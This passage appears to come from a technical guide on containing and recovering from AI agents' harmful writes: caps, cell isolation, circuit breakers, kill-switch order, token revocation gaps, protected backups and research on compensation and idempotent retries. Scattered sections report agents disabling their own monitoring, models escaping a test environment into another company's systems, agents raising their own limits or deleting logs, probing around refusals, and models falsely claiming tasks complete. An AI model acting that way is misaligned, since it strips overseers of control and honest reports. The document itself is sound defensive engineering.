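Caps and staged releases give little protection against one command that empties a table. A cell-based design limits that damage by dividing the service into several independent copies, each of which handles some of the customers and shares no data with the others. AWS's design guidance *REL10-BP03* gives the example of ten cells serving 100 requests. If one cell fails, 90 per cent of the requests are unaffected.

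Suppose the shop has 60,000 customers and assigns them to ten equal cells by customer number. Each cell has its own database and credential. An agent working in one cell can delete at most 6,000 customer records, even if it runs a command that deletes every record it can reach. For those 6,000 customers, though, the failure is as bad as it would be without cells.

The arrangement fails if the agent holds all ten credentials, and it is tempting to grant them all when a task involves the whole customer base. It also fails if the cells share something that the agent can change. According to AWS, cells have to share the router that sends each request to the right cell, and it should be kept as simple as possible. A wrong write to the router's settings could misdirect every customer's requests.

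AWS's *Cell deployment* recommends releasing changes to one cell, or copy of the service, at a time and reversing them at the first sign of trouble. It also warns that a company may end up running tens to thousands of cells, which requires extensive automation. A small company could get much of the benefit by keeping each country's customers in a separate database.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically blocks further actions once errors or volumes pass a set limit. Unlike a cap, it responds to signs of trouble, so it can stop an agent well before the agent reaches its permitted total.

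Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes a breaker with three states. While closed, it lets calls through and counts recent failures. If failures exceed a threshold within a given period, the breaker opens, rejects every call and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes again if these succeed and reopens if they fail.

Engineers designed the circuit breaker pattern for services that fail temporarily. In one of Microsoft's software libraries, the breaker waits five seconds before testing the service again. That makes sense for an overloaded database, which may recover by itself, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably still misunderstand it five seconds later. A breaker that opens because of an agent's writes should stay open until a person has reviewed them. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends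 letting administrators open or close a breaker by hand and logging the calls that fail while it is open.

Suppose a breaker opens after ten errors within a minute, and an agent makes 20 bad writes a second. The share of bad writes that produce an error determines how much damage the agent does before the breaker opens.

| Share of bad writes that cause an error | Bad writes before the tenth error, on average | Time |
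|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 second |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| 0.5% | The breaker usually stays closed, with about six errors a minute | No automatic stop |

A wrong price normally causes no error, so a breaker for an agent needs triggers based on what the writes contain. The shop's breaker could open when more than 5 per cent of price edits in ten minutes change a price by over 30 per cent, when deletions rise above their usual level, or when employees reverse several of the agent's changes. It should also open after the gateway repeatedly refuses the agent's requests, since the agent may be looking for a way around a limit. A percentage trigger needs a minimum number of calls, or one unusual edit out of two would open the breaker.

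Such triggers will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as a clearance sale with 40 per cent off. They also detect a pattern only after several bad actions, so they cannot stop the first deletion.

### The order of an emergency stop

Closing the chat window or ending the agent's main program may not stop the work. Sub-agents may still be running on other machines, and a job the agent scheduled last week may start again at midnight. Responders therefore need a fixed order of steps for stopping an agent.

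| Step | What responders do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new writes | Set the gateway to refuse all writes from the agent and its sub-agents | This takes effect at once, even if the agent's credentials remain valid |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancel every credential in the inventory and the right to obtain new ones | The agent may have a route that avoids the gateway |
| 3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Pause their machines and disable their schedules | They may hold their own credentials or restart later |
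| 4. Hold queued events | Pause delivery of messages that the agent's writes have already produced | A wrong price can still trigger emails after the agent has stopped |
| 5. Preserve logs | Copy logs, conversations and temporary files | Responders need them to find every affected record |

If several people are available, one can hold the queues while another revokes credentials. In the third step, responders should pause machines rather than delete them, because deleting them may destroy evidence needed in the fifth step.

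The controls for stopping an agent have to work when other systems fail. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own access controls kept engineers from some of the tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in to the dashboard because its login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in a drill on 7 April 2026. An operator can run a smaller drill with a harmless agent in a test environment, measure the time from the alarm to the agent's last write, and use that time instead of a guess in the formula for the number of wrong records.

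### Why a revoked token may still work

Many systems issue self-contained tokens, like the one the shop's broker gives its support agent. The target system checks the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. The check is fast and still works if the issuer is down, but the target system receives no notice when someone revokes the token.

If an administrator revokes a 60-minute token at minute 10, the token can keep working for another 50 minutes. An agent making 20 writes a second could make 60,000 writes in that time. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this time in proportion, so a five-minute token can work for less than five minutes after revocation.

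A revocation request can return a success code without revoking the token. IETF's *RFC 7009*, the standard for such requests, provides for cancelling a token and, where applicable, others from the same grant. AuthHero, a small identity project, doesn't store access tokens and so can't revoke them individually, but it still answers the request with a success code, according to its documentation page, also titled *RFC 7009*. A responder who saw that code might think the agent had lost its access.

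The target system can instead check the token with the issuer on every call, which closes the gap but adds a delay and makes each call depend on the issuer. Alternatively, the issuer can notify the target system when it revokes access. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service and the target systems exchange these notices directly.

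According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the system aims to respond almost immediately, but a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An agent making 20 writes a second could make 18,000 in that time. The system's tokens last up to 28 hours, so someone with a stolen token may have access for longer than before if nobody notices the theft. Microsoft also warns that changes to group membership can take up to a day to apply, which makes removing an agent from a privileged group a poor emergency stop.

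Agents often use application accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can mark such an account as compromised and have Microsoft's identity service revoke its access quickly. This works only if the account's tokens contain a particular marker, so operators should check for it before an emergency. A separate policy must stop the application from signing in again.

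All these delays are reasons to block writes at the gateway first.

### Stopping halfway, and doing the work by hand

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 40 coffee machines between two warehouses in the stock system. It subtracts them from the first warehouse, and someone stops it before it adds them to the second. The shop has 40 machines it can't sell because no record shows where they are.

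A cap can cause the same problem. If an agent is adding sales tax to 1,200 prices and the gateway stops it after 500, the catalog contains 500 prices with tax and 700 without. Every price looks plausible, and a second agent that restarts the job may add tax to the first 500 again. The gateway can avoid this by comparing the planned number of changes with the cap before the first write. For jobs of unknown size, the harness should record which items are complete so a person or a new agent can continue from the right place.

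Responders also need to be able to choose whether to stop the agent immediately or let it finish its current item. Letting it finish is better when each item is small and the writes are probably correct, as when an agent reaches its time limit. An immediate stop is usually better when the writes are doing harm, because at 20 writes a second, every 30 seconds of delay adds 600 records to repair.

If the shop stops its agent, which handles 400 refund requests a day, and three employees can each handle 60, the backlog grows by 220 a day. The shop has to decide in advance which requests come first, and the employees need their own access and written instructions. The shop can test this arrangement by switching the agent off for an afternoon. Without a workable fallback, a manager who suspects a problem has a strong reason to wait for more proof while the agent keeps making changes.

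### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

A cap doesn't reliably limit an agent that can edit the file where the cap is stored. The agent may change it without any hostile motive. If someone asks it to fix a failed import and the error message reads "limit of 500 records reached", raising the limit to 5,000 is an obvious fix. Similarly, an agent asked to reduce unnecessary alerts may silence the alarm for its own errors, and an agent clearing a full disk may delete the log of what it did.

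In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened some of the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The operator should therefore keep limits, alert rules and logs under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The agent's harness may add log entries but should not be able to edit or delete them. The gateway should also keep its own record of each call, because a harness that the agent has altered could leave entries out. Only a person should be able to raise a limit, ideally with a second person's approval. Repeating the credential search will show whether the agent can still reach any of these systems.

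An alert should also sound when expected information stops arriving. If the agent's log normally gains an entry every few seconds, ten minutes without one while the database is still changing is a reason to block the agent's writes.

### What US banks were doing in November 2026

Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes how some large companies apply these measures, but it relies on unnamed banking and industry sources and doesn't identify which banks took which steps. The sources linked the changes to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sources also said that no bank had so far suffered such an incident.

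Four sources described banks limiting what their agents can access and separating those agents from critical systems. Four also described reviews of "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. Three said banks had tested, reinforced or extended existing controls that keep passwords, activity records and security settings away from agents.

The evidence for the caps is thinner. Reuters attributes the limits on how long an agent can run and the limits on how much work it can do to one source each. One source also described tests of backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case a bank has to shut an agent down.

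The Reuters article gives no figures for these limits and no results from the tests. It is reasonable evidence that several banks took the problem seriously, but a bank can review its kill switch without measuring how long it takes to stop an agent.

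## Undoing changes and restoring data

Stopping an agent prevents further wrong writes but doesn't repair the earlier ones. After the shop corrects the coffee machine's price, it still has to deal with 150 orders at €48, and it can't take back the emails.

### Three kinds of writes

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible.

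| Kind of write | Examples | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a price, moving a file, editing a setting | Put the old value back |
| Compensatable | Charging a card, booking a delivery, ordering stock | Refund, cancel or return, often for a fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing a secret, deleting the only copy of a file | Limit the harm, for example by replacing a leaked key |

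A compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but the charge and the refund both stay on the card statement, and the shop may still owe the card company a fee.

Even a price change is reversible only if someone has kept the old price. Before each write, the gateway can save the old value, the new value and the time. Before restoring the old value, the recovery program should check that the record still contains the value the agent wrote. If an employee has since set the price to €450 for a sale, restoring €480 would overwrite the sale price.

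A write can become harder to undo as time passes. The shop may be able to cancel an order for 200 coffee machines without charge until the supplier ships them. After that, it may only be able to return them at its own expense. Railway delays volume deletions by 48 hours, and they can be reversed during that time. Responders should therefore deal first with the effects that will soon become permanent, even if others look more serious.

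### The order of a recovery

Once the agent has stopped and its queued events are on hold, responders have to find the first wrong write. The gateway's log records it at 09:00, six hours before the shop's employee noticed the wrong price, so the time of the first complaint is a poor guide. Responders should also check the agent's earlier runs, because the same misplaced decimal point may have affected another product last week. If a backup from 08:00 already contains that error, restoring it won't correct that product's price.

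Next, responders look for everything that other programs derived from the wrong value, such as the orders and invoices at €48. If all the shop's programs record the ID of the event that triggered them, one search can find most of these effects. Otherwise, responders have to find them by matching products, prices and times.

This search should include the agent's own memory. If the agent has saved a note that the coffee machine costs €48, it may write that wrong price again next week. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks in *Always-On Agents*. They ask whether someone could roll back the information derived from each stored item and the decisions that item affected. The works in their sample focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it.

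Responders then choose how to repair the data. A snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment.

| Method | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse each wrong change | There are few wrong writes and the log is complete | Missing some of them |
| Restore a whole snapshot | Nobody can list all the damage | Losing valid work done since the snapshot |
| Restore a snapshot separately and copy back the damaged records | Many records are wrong, but valid work has continued | The old records may conflict with newer ones |

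Suppose an agent deletes 4,000 customer records at 09:00, and staff notice at 15:00. They can load a snapshot from 08:59 into a separate database and copy only those 4,000 records back. If a cascading delete also removed the customers' orders, staff have to restore the customers first, because each order must refer to an existing customer.

When an error has spread to dependent systems, staff should correct the source first and keep connectors paused until the data on both sides is correct. They should then refresh the website's cache and search index, amend orders and invoices, and finally rerun reports and forecasts. A person should contact customers and suppliers who have already acted on the wrong information.

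To verify the recovery, responders need evidence from outside the damaged system. They can compare the orders with the payment provider's list of charges, count the machines in the warehouse and place a test order. A search that finds no product priced at €48 shows only that this value is gone. The agent should get its write access back only after someone has fixed the cause, and with a low cap at first.

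### What restoring a database leaves behind

Restoring the shop's whole database to 08:59 would correct the price, but it would also erase the shop's record of who had paid. The payment provider would still have charged 150 cards €48 each, a total of €7,200. The customers would still expect their machines, and the supplier would still have the purchase order. PocketOS had a similar mismatch with Stripe.

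The restore would also erase six hours of valid work, including orders for other products and address changes. Responders should copy the damaged database before replacing it because, although it contains the wrong price, it also has the only record of much of that work.

Programs may also repeat actions they completed after the snapshot. If a supplier's invoice was unpaid at 08:59 and the shop paid it at 10:00, the restored database lists it as unpaid, and the payment program may pay it again. An email program can resend messages for the same reason. Responders should keep both programs off until they have compared the restored records with those of the payment provider and the email service.

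A restore can also bring back deleted customer data. If the shop deleted an account at 11:00 at a customer's request, staff have to delete it again after the restore.

### Backups the agent can't delete

If the shop makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, restoring the backup loses 16 hours of work. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to no more than an hour, provided each one finishes on time.

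Point-in-time recovery can reduce data loss to seconds. The database system keeps a full copy and a log of every later change. To recover, it loads the copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the deletion. Responders need the exact time of the deletion, because replaying past it deletes the data again. The log also has to be stored outside the database, or the deletion may erase it too.

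How long to keep the copies depends on how long an error could go unnoticed. Seven days of logs are enough for a deletion that breaks the website at once, but not for one that shows up only in the monthly invoices. Keeping some weekly and monthly copies for longer allows recovery from errors found late, at modest cost.

Backups need their own account, with credentials that no agent can obtain. A program in that account can safely read the live data through a read-only credential and store the copy itself, so the live system holds no credential for the backup storage. At PocketOS, a single call appeared to remove both the volume and its backups. A copy under a separate account would have spared Crane much of that uncertainty.

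Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a copy before a set date. In the strictest versions, even an administrator can't remove the lock early. The lock doesn't guarantee new copies, because an agent with enough access can still disable the backup schedule. Such an agent could also delete the encryption key, which would make every copy unreadable. The key therefore needs the same protection as the backups, and the system should send an alert when a backup is missing or much smaller than the last one.

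A backup can also finish without an error and still lack data the shop needs, for example because nobody added last month's new table to it. A restore drill is the best way to find such problems. The operator loads the backup into an isolated environment that has no credentials for live email or payments, starts the application and checks for specific recent records. Someone who didn't write the recovery instructions should follow them in the drill, since their author may be away when the shop has to restore its data.

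The drill also measures how long recovery takes. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about two hours and 47 minutes, before the database replays its log. If the shop can't be offline that long, it needs faster storage, a smaller database or a second system ready to take over.

### Sagas

Restoring a backup is a drastic way to fix one failed step in an ordinary task. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a more limited remedy. A saga divides a long job into smaller transactions, each with its own compensation. Each transaction commits immediately, so other programs don't have to wait for the whole job. If a later step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

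Suppose the shop's order agent reserves a coffee machine, charges the customer €480 and books a delivery. The warehouse then rejects the order because the last machine is damaged.

| Completed step | Compensation, starting from the bottom row | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the machine | Release the reservation | Another customer saw "sold out" and left |
| Charge €480 | Refund €480 | A card fee and two entries on the statement |
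| Book the delivery | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the software released the machine first, another customer could buy it while the original delivery was still booked.

Compensations can fail too. If each of the three succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is

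0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 94.1%

Out of 1,000 orders that fail at this point, about 59 would need further repair. With ten such compensations instead of three, about 183 would need it.

Retrying each failed compensation once would raise the figure for three steps to about 99.9 per cent, if the retry's outcome were independent of the first attempt. In practice, a retry often helps less, because the outage that prevented the first refund may also prevent the retry. The refund must also be safe to repeat, or the customer may get €960 back.

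An agent needs extra permissions to compensate for its own actions. For example, an agent that could only charge cards could then also issue refunds, including wrongful ones. The operator can avoid this by giving the refund credential to a separate recovery program, which accepts only refunds that match a charge in its log.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Conventional sagas rely on a programmer who knows the steps beforehand, but an agent chooses them at run time. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recovery program that works from a log of what the agent did. Developers can add it to existing agent frameworks without rewriting the agent.

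RAC logs each tool call as pending before running it, then marks it as completed or failed. After a failure, RAC takes up to three steps.

1. If the error looks temporary, it repeats the call, waiting between attempts.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool call.
3. If that fails as well, it reconstructs the order of the agent's actions from the log and compensates for them in reverse.

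To compensate for a flight booking, RAC has to call `cancel_flight`, the tool that reverses `book_flight`, with the booking's confirmation number. Developers can specify the tool and its input in the agent framework or in the tool's MCP description. If they don't, RAC uses a language model to infer them. Afterwards, it sends the agent a report of what failed and what it reversed, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

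Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, which has a model plan the whole task and its compensations in advance. They used simulated customer service tasks and a set of planning problems, including three new problems with failures that the prompt didn't mention. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs of each problem.

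| Test | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail service | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom service | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Last of three bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

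The customer service scores also count a task as successful if the agent hands it to a person without leaving side effects. This hides a large difference in the telecom results, where RAC completed 99 per cent of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2 per cent.

The last test is the clearest test of reversal. The agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC did this in two of three runs. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and every other method failed all three. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucinations and say that firm conclusions need more results. The breakdown tests are weaker evidence for compensation, since retrying solves the temporary breakdown and RAC recorded no compensations for the permanent one.

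Perera and colleagues report that RAC is at least 1.5 to 8 times better than model-based recovery in both speed and token use on complex problems. One planning task took RAC 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens, compared with 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens for SagaLLM. On the group booking, RAC was faster but used 189,000 tokens, compared with SagaLLM's 95,000. The comparison depends on a rebuilt version of SagaLLM, because the published code didn't run and its developers didn't reply.

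If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which nobody needs to "unprint". But an email tool also has no compensation, and RAC would treat it the same way. An operator should therefore list the irreversible tools and have the recovery program report any use of them.

RAC also reverses every step it can, even those unrelated to the failure. If a compensation fails, the published algorithm stops the rollback and reports an error, so in the coffee machine order, a failed refund would also leave the stock reserved. RAC normally starts after an error, so it wouldn't respond to a wrong price unless a developer had set it up to check for one.

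### STRATUS

Cloud repairs need a different trigger, because a command can succeed and still make an outage worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of specialized agents that detect failures in cloud services, diagnose them and attempt repairs. A state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them, controls the sequence.

STRATUS treats a repair attempt as a transaction. If the attempt makes the service worse, STRATUS reverses it and tries a different repair. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. For example, an agent might move an overloaded service to another server and raise its error rate from 4 to 9 per cent. STRATUS would move the service back before trying something else, such as giving it more memory. Without the reversal, the second repair would have to fix both the original fault and the bad move.

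Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, its repair success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. They attribute much of its success on complex problems to its ability to undo and retry. The ratio alone doesn't show that STRATUS is reliable, since an improvement from 20 to 30 per cent would produce it.

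Unlike GuardedAct, which simulates a repair first, STRATUS detects a harmful repair only after it affects the service. Customers of a live system could therefore encounter errors before STRATUS reverses the repair. The method also depends on what the health check measures and when. A slow memory leak, for example, may look harmless for an hour.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, includes STRATUS among its examples of good practice for agents. It notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so STRATUS's results may not carry over to a company's live services.

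### When a payment times out

RAC repeats a call when the error looks temporary, as timeouts usually do. But a timeout means only that no reply arrived. A payment provider, for example, may have charged the card before the connection failed, so repeating the request could charge it again.

| What happened to the first request | A plain retry | A retry with a valid idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Pays once | Pays once |
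| It went through, but the reply was lost | Pays twice | Pays once |
| It is still on its way | Pays twice | Pays once |

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to €480 is idempotent, but charging a card €480 normally isn't. An idempotency key, which is a unique label for the payment, makes the charge safe to repeat. The harness creates the key, saves it and sends it with the request. The provider stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result instead of charging the card again.

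This works only if the provider supports such keys and still has this one on record. The harness also has to use the same key for every attempt at a payment and a new key for each new payment. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues calculate the key from the task, the tool and the arguments. If a task calls for two identical payments, they get the same key, and the provider ignores the second. If the model rewords the payment reference before retrying, the key changes and the customer may pay twice. It is safer for the harness to assign a key to each intended payment before the first attempt.

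UndoBench compares each run that has a fault with a normal run of the same task, so that it doesn't count tasks the model couldn't do anyway as failed recoveries. In the main test, two small Llama models completed 83.54 per cent of the normal tasks. When the service made the change but its reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.72 per cent of the cases they could complete without the fault. Plain retries duplicated an effect in 53.33 per cent of trials.

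Larger models didn't solve the problem. With plain retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.08 per cent of the cases it could otherwise complete, and GLM-5.2 in 21.89 per cent. Adding idempotency keys to every write raised their combined rate only to 33.20 per cent, because only three of the 12 test workflows used services that supported the keys. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, the rate rose to 97.24 per cent with no duplicates. Operators therefore have good reason to check whether a service supports idempotency keys before giving an agent access to it.

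If a service doesn't support keys, the harness can check the status of the first request before retrying. Sah and colleagues tested this with the same two models on four multi-step workflows, and varied when the fault occurred. The table shows how often the models recovered in cases they could otherwise complete.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
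|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys where supported | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check the status, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Status checks helped a great deal when the change was complete, but much less when it was half finished. One workflow could continue after the check confirmed that a new cloud service was running. In another, a leftover Git lock file blocked the next attempt, and in a third, the check couldn't detect an unfinished upload. To recover from a half-finished change, an agent needs a way to inspect it and permission to repair it.

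Sah and colleagues used simulated services and introduced only one fault per run. They also added the status-check method after the main study, so that result needs confirmation.

### Recovering when the outcome is unclear

A status check can also mislead, because the first request may still be on its way when the check finds no payment. An immediate retry could then pay twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a check for such cases.

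Their software keeps a set *B* of every situation that fits the evidence so far. It permits an action only if the action would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any situation in *B*. After a timeout, *B* contains all three rows of the earlier payment table, so the software blocks a plain retry. A status check that finds no payment removes the second row but leaves the third. If the provider guarantees that requests finish or expire within ten minutes, the agent can wait that long, check again and retry safely if there is still no payment.

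Compensations, such as refunds, go through the same check because they can time out too. The software doesn't treat a compensation as complete until the evidence rules out every other possibility.

Zhu and colleagues tested two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated situations each. In one condition, the models received the evidence and proposed actions. In the other, they also received a recommended next step from a planning program. The same safety check applied in both.

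| Result | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with confirmed safe completion | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Proposed actions | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals that the check blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

The advice clearly helped, but the models may not have been necessary. In a separate test of 37 situations, which included those 29, ordinary software without a language model completed 28, whether it used simple rules or the planning program. Only eight of the 37 were outside the original 29, so the rules must have completed at least 20 of the 29. Each model completed 15 with advice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models could make only eight proposals per task and the software could make up to 96 decisions. Still, it suggests that an operator should try fixed recovery rules before asking a model to decide. Zhu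 and colleagues didn't test whether advice from simple rules would have helped the models as much as advice from the planner.

The simulation also made recovery easier than it would be with a real provider. The software received a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, whereas a payment company may document only some of them. If the list leaves out the outcome that happened, the check can approve a harmful action.

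Sometimes the software has no safe action left. In one of the 37 situations, the requested change had gone through, but the provider offered no way to confirm it, so the software correctly left the task unresolved. Zhu and colleagues recommend that when the software hands a task to a person, it should list the requests already sent, their known effects, the outcomes still possible and the work still to do. For a payment, that person could then call the provider about the specific transaction before anyone tries to pay again.
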